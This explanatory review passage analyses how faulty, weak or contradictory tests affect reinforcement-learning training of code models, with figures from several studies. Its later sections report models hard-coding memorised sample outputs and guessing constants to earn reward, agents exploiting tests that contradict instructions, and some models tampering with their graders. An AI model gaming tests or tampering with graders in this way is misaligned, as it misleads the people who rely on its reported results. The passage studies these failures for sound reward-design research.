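| Five correct | 0.8 | +0.32 | 0 | −0.38 |
| One with the same mistake as the tests | 1.0 | +1.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Two poor | 0.5 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

Both kinds of reward favour the program with the mistake. A reward based on the share of tests passed still favours correct programs over poor ones, but the all-or-nothing reward discourages both equally.

If no program in the group made that mistake, the wrong outputs would take 0.2 off every correct program's score, and the correct programs would still score higher than the poor ones. Wu and colleagues use this argument to explain why the roughly 5% of wrong outputs they measured under voting may do limited harm. All eight programs face the same tests, so errors that affect them equally partly cancel out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting only some of the programs don't cancel out.

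### Adding faulty problems on purpose

Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of faulty test. Their normal training set had 8,520 contest problems, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test within the time limit. In one experiment they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed the tests. The model settled at a lower level of performance and stopped improving on the evaluation problems.

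They suspect that the model learned to avoid correct algorithms that the faulty tests had rejected. Some other program must have passed for that to happen, because a problem that every program failed would have had no effect on the model under their reward. The harm therefore probably came from problems whose tests rejected correct programs but accepted some wrong ones.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of an earlier model, DeepCoder. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They think the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs that were too slow to pass stronger tests.

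The experiments show that faulty tests can do serious damage. The researchers don't say what share of the problems was faulty, so the results don't show how many faulty tests it takes. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in difficulty or subject.

### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and deliberately corrupted the test results. Each time the model attempted a problem, the system had a fixed chance of swapping passes and failures for the whole group.

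When trained with correct results, the model passed 89.0% of the tests on 90 other problems. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this score by less than 1 percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. Performance fell substantially at 40%. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

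(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At an error rate of 20%, the average update still points in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength, and at 50% it disappears. Errors that change the order of programs within a group seem to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, reversing individual programs 86.4% and reversing individual test results 85.4%, compared with 90.0% without errors. Most of these comparisons used only two training runs.

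Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general rule for random errors. Let

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted.

In their model of GRPO, the share of correct programs rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks matched this prediction. The error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for the CodeContests tests give a J of about 0.46. If those errors were random, a model could still learn from these tests, but more slowly.

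But J can be negative on some tasks even when the dataset's average is high. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one wrong expected output makes every correct program for that task fail. If the tests also accept some wrong programs, J for that task is below zero. For a task with no solution, J isn't defined, because there are no correct programs to accept. Rad and colleagues note that GRPO can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces. The model can never produce one for a task with no solution.

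### Errors that recur on the same task

In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the errors changed each time the model returned to a problem, whereas a faulty real test makes the same error every time. If random errors affect a fifth of attempts, a correct program still gets the right reward about eight times in ten, but a test with a wrong expected output always rejects it. Plesner and colleagues say their experiments don't cover such persistent errors.

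In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied persistent errors in a real test collection, having chosen the main analyses and the threshold for harm in advance. Zhang trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, in two sets of five runs. One set earned rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 extra tests per task.

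The weaker tests inflated the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 other problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the threshold for harm.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original, weak tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 48% of them wrong. The others failed for reasons such as defects in the extra tests. The model produced the same kinds of wrong output before training, and the share of such programs among those rewarded didn't grow during training.

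GRPO partly explains this. If a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones over the correct ones. When every passing program in the group is wrong, training favours only wrong programs. According to the extra tests, this happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program.

The small gap is limited evidence that weak tests do little harm, because training improved scores on the other problems by only about 2 to 3 points. Even an effect of 0.75 points would have been about a third of that gain. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training.

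The result was different for larger tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* examines SWE-Gym, a training set of real bug reports and fixes from software projects. The audit described earlier found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that reject correct fixes. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different selections of 512 tasks, with three runs per selection.

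| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks, without those the untrained model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

The audited selection matched the original in size and difficulty but left out tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, except for some that the researchers had repaired. Training on it raised scores by 2.4 points more on one benchmark and 2.7 more on the other. With three runs, individual results overlapped, but every run on the audited tasks had a higher average gain than every run on the original tasks.

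One task is to phase out a feature of the data library pandas, based on a bug report that doesn't say how to word the warning to users. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, every program added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the others failed only because their wording was different. Training therefore rewarded the model for matching a sentence it couldn't have known was required.

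Tests that accept wrong fixes mattered less in the same experiment. At least 26% of the distinct passing fixes were wrong. The extra tests caught about a quarter of these but made little measurable difference to the final scores. The benchmarks' own tests may accept similar mistakes, so the final scores can't show whether the model had started making fewer of them.

### Why the results differ

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) compared 58 studies of unreliable rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Much of the disagreement among the studies disappears once random errors are separated from recurring ones, and errors confined to one task are separated from those a model can exploit on many.

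| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each attempt | A system that reverses results at random | Slower learning, with small losses at moderate rates |
| Fixed to a particular task | One wrong expected output | From no measurable effect to a loss of several points |
| Triggered by something the model can repeat on many tasks | A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain word | Progress stops or performance collapses |

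This explains how one paper can call an imperfect verifier "good enough" while another, by Zhu and Kang, calls noisy data "destructive". According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct mathematics answers with the model's own wrong answers. Those errors were the same every time, and the model already tended to make them. The average score on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

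*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) also describes controlled arithmetic experiments in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

Most faults in synthetic tasks probably belong in the middle row, because a wrong output for one problem doesn't help with the next. But a generator that often makes the same mistake could produce errors that belong in the bottom row. For example, if many problem statements set impossible time limits but the tests use only small inputs, brute force is rewarded on all of them. A similar effect may explain why weak tests did much damage in Chen and colleagues' experiment but little in Zhang's. Brute force works on many contest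 problems, whereas the mistakes that MBPP's weak tests accept are mostly unrelated to each other.

Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score by less than 4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies they cover that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the experiments described here varied only the share of unsolvable tasks, so the results apply to those tasks only insofar as their tests contain errors.

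### Guessing and contradictory tests

When a model can't solve a task, it may try to earn some reward anyway. Wu and colleagues checked 700 outputs from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, and found signs of this in 60 (8.6%). In 56 of these, the program contained sample inputs and outputs that the model had memorised, and in the other four it printed a constant or another degenerate guess.

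Of the 60 hard-coded programs, 59 failed, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so hard-coding did not inflate the benchmark score. But by the researchers' count, 566 of the 700 outputs passed, so the 59 made up 44% of the 134 failures. That suggests hard-coding was a common last resort. The count is puzzling, though, because it implies a pass rate of 81%, well above the 56% and 63% that the paper reports for its two main models on this benchmark.

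These were benchmark problems with human-written statements, so the inspection doesn't show how often guessing earned reward during training. An unsolvable task has no correct program that could score higher than a guess. If the tests include the sample from the statement, a program that prints the sample's output earns part of the reward under Wu and colleagues' scheme, which gives it a positive advantage when the other programs pass no tests.

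Tests can also contradict the problem statement, so that no program can satisfy both. Because the reward depends only on the tests, training on these tasks would reward an agent for following the tests instead of the instructions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* notes, citing the ImpossibleBench benchmark, that coding agents exploit such tests.

Agents can also raise their reward by changing the tests or the grading program, if they have access to them. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, some models learned to tamper with their graders, most readily when honest work earned little reward. An unsolvable task with faithful tests is an extreme case, since honest work can't earn the full reward. Keeping the grader where the model can't change it prevents tampering but doesn't fix errors in the tests.

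### Filtering by pass rate

Developers often have a model attempt every task before training and remove those that it always passes or always fails. If a model solves a task with probability q on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

A group of eight attempts at a task has a 99% chance of including both passes and failures if each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, a 34% chance if each has a 5% chance, and no chance if the task can't be solved. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns only from these mixed groups, so filtering out unsolvable tasks saves computation.

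In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) used such a filter on two sets of synthetic tasks. From AceCode-89K they removed tasks that an older model, CodeLlama-Instruct, had always passed or always failed, which left 11,937 of about 89,000. From a 10,000-task version of KodCode, they selected tasks on which the weaker of two models had mixed results, then kept the 2,695 harder ones. Chen and colleagues similarly dropped every contest problem that DeepSeek-R1 had failed in all eight attempts.

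The filter removes tasks that no program can pass, but it keeps the faulty tasks that mislead a model most. The SWE-Gym study measured this in training on the original tasks. Of the 77 tasks that the untrained model never solved, 57 (74%) had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Those 57 tasks produced 11.1% of all groups but 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, while the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved produced 19.5% of the mixed-reward groups.

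Removing the never-solved tasks therefore eliminated 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that came from faulty tasks. That fits the results in the table, where this filter brought no overall improvement while the audit did. Wu and colleagues' rule of removing tasks on which GPT-5 passed no tests has the same weakness, because a task with wrong tests stays in if GPT-5 passes even one of them.

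The filter also discards hard but sound tasks, some of which would become useful as the model improves. In the SWE-Gym study, 7.6% of training attempts at never-solved tasks that had passed the audit earned a reward, compared with 0.8% of attempts at those with faulty tests.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar change on benchmark problems. Before training, their smaller model had failed some LiveCodeBench problems in all 64 attempts. After training, it could solve 30 of these problems in one version of the benchmark and 23 in another. Their mathematics experiments also suggest that hard problems are especially useful for training. Training on 2,200 problems that the model solved at most 6 times in 16 gave a score of 65.9% on a contest benchmark, compared with 63.3% for training on the full set of 49,000.

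Some training methods reduce this loss by discarding only the groups in which every program gets the same reward, and keeping the tasks in the dataset so the model can try them again later. This uses more compute, because the model also keeps retrying the impossible tasks.

Another option is to repair the tasks. When the SWE-Gym researchers added a missing requirement to a bug report, the untrained model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks. The new text could not give away the solution, and the repaired task had to pass when audited again.
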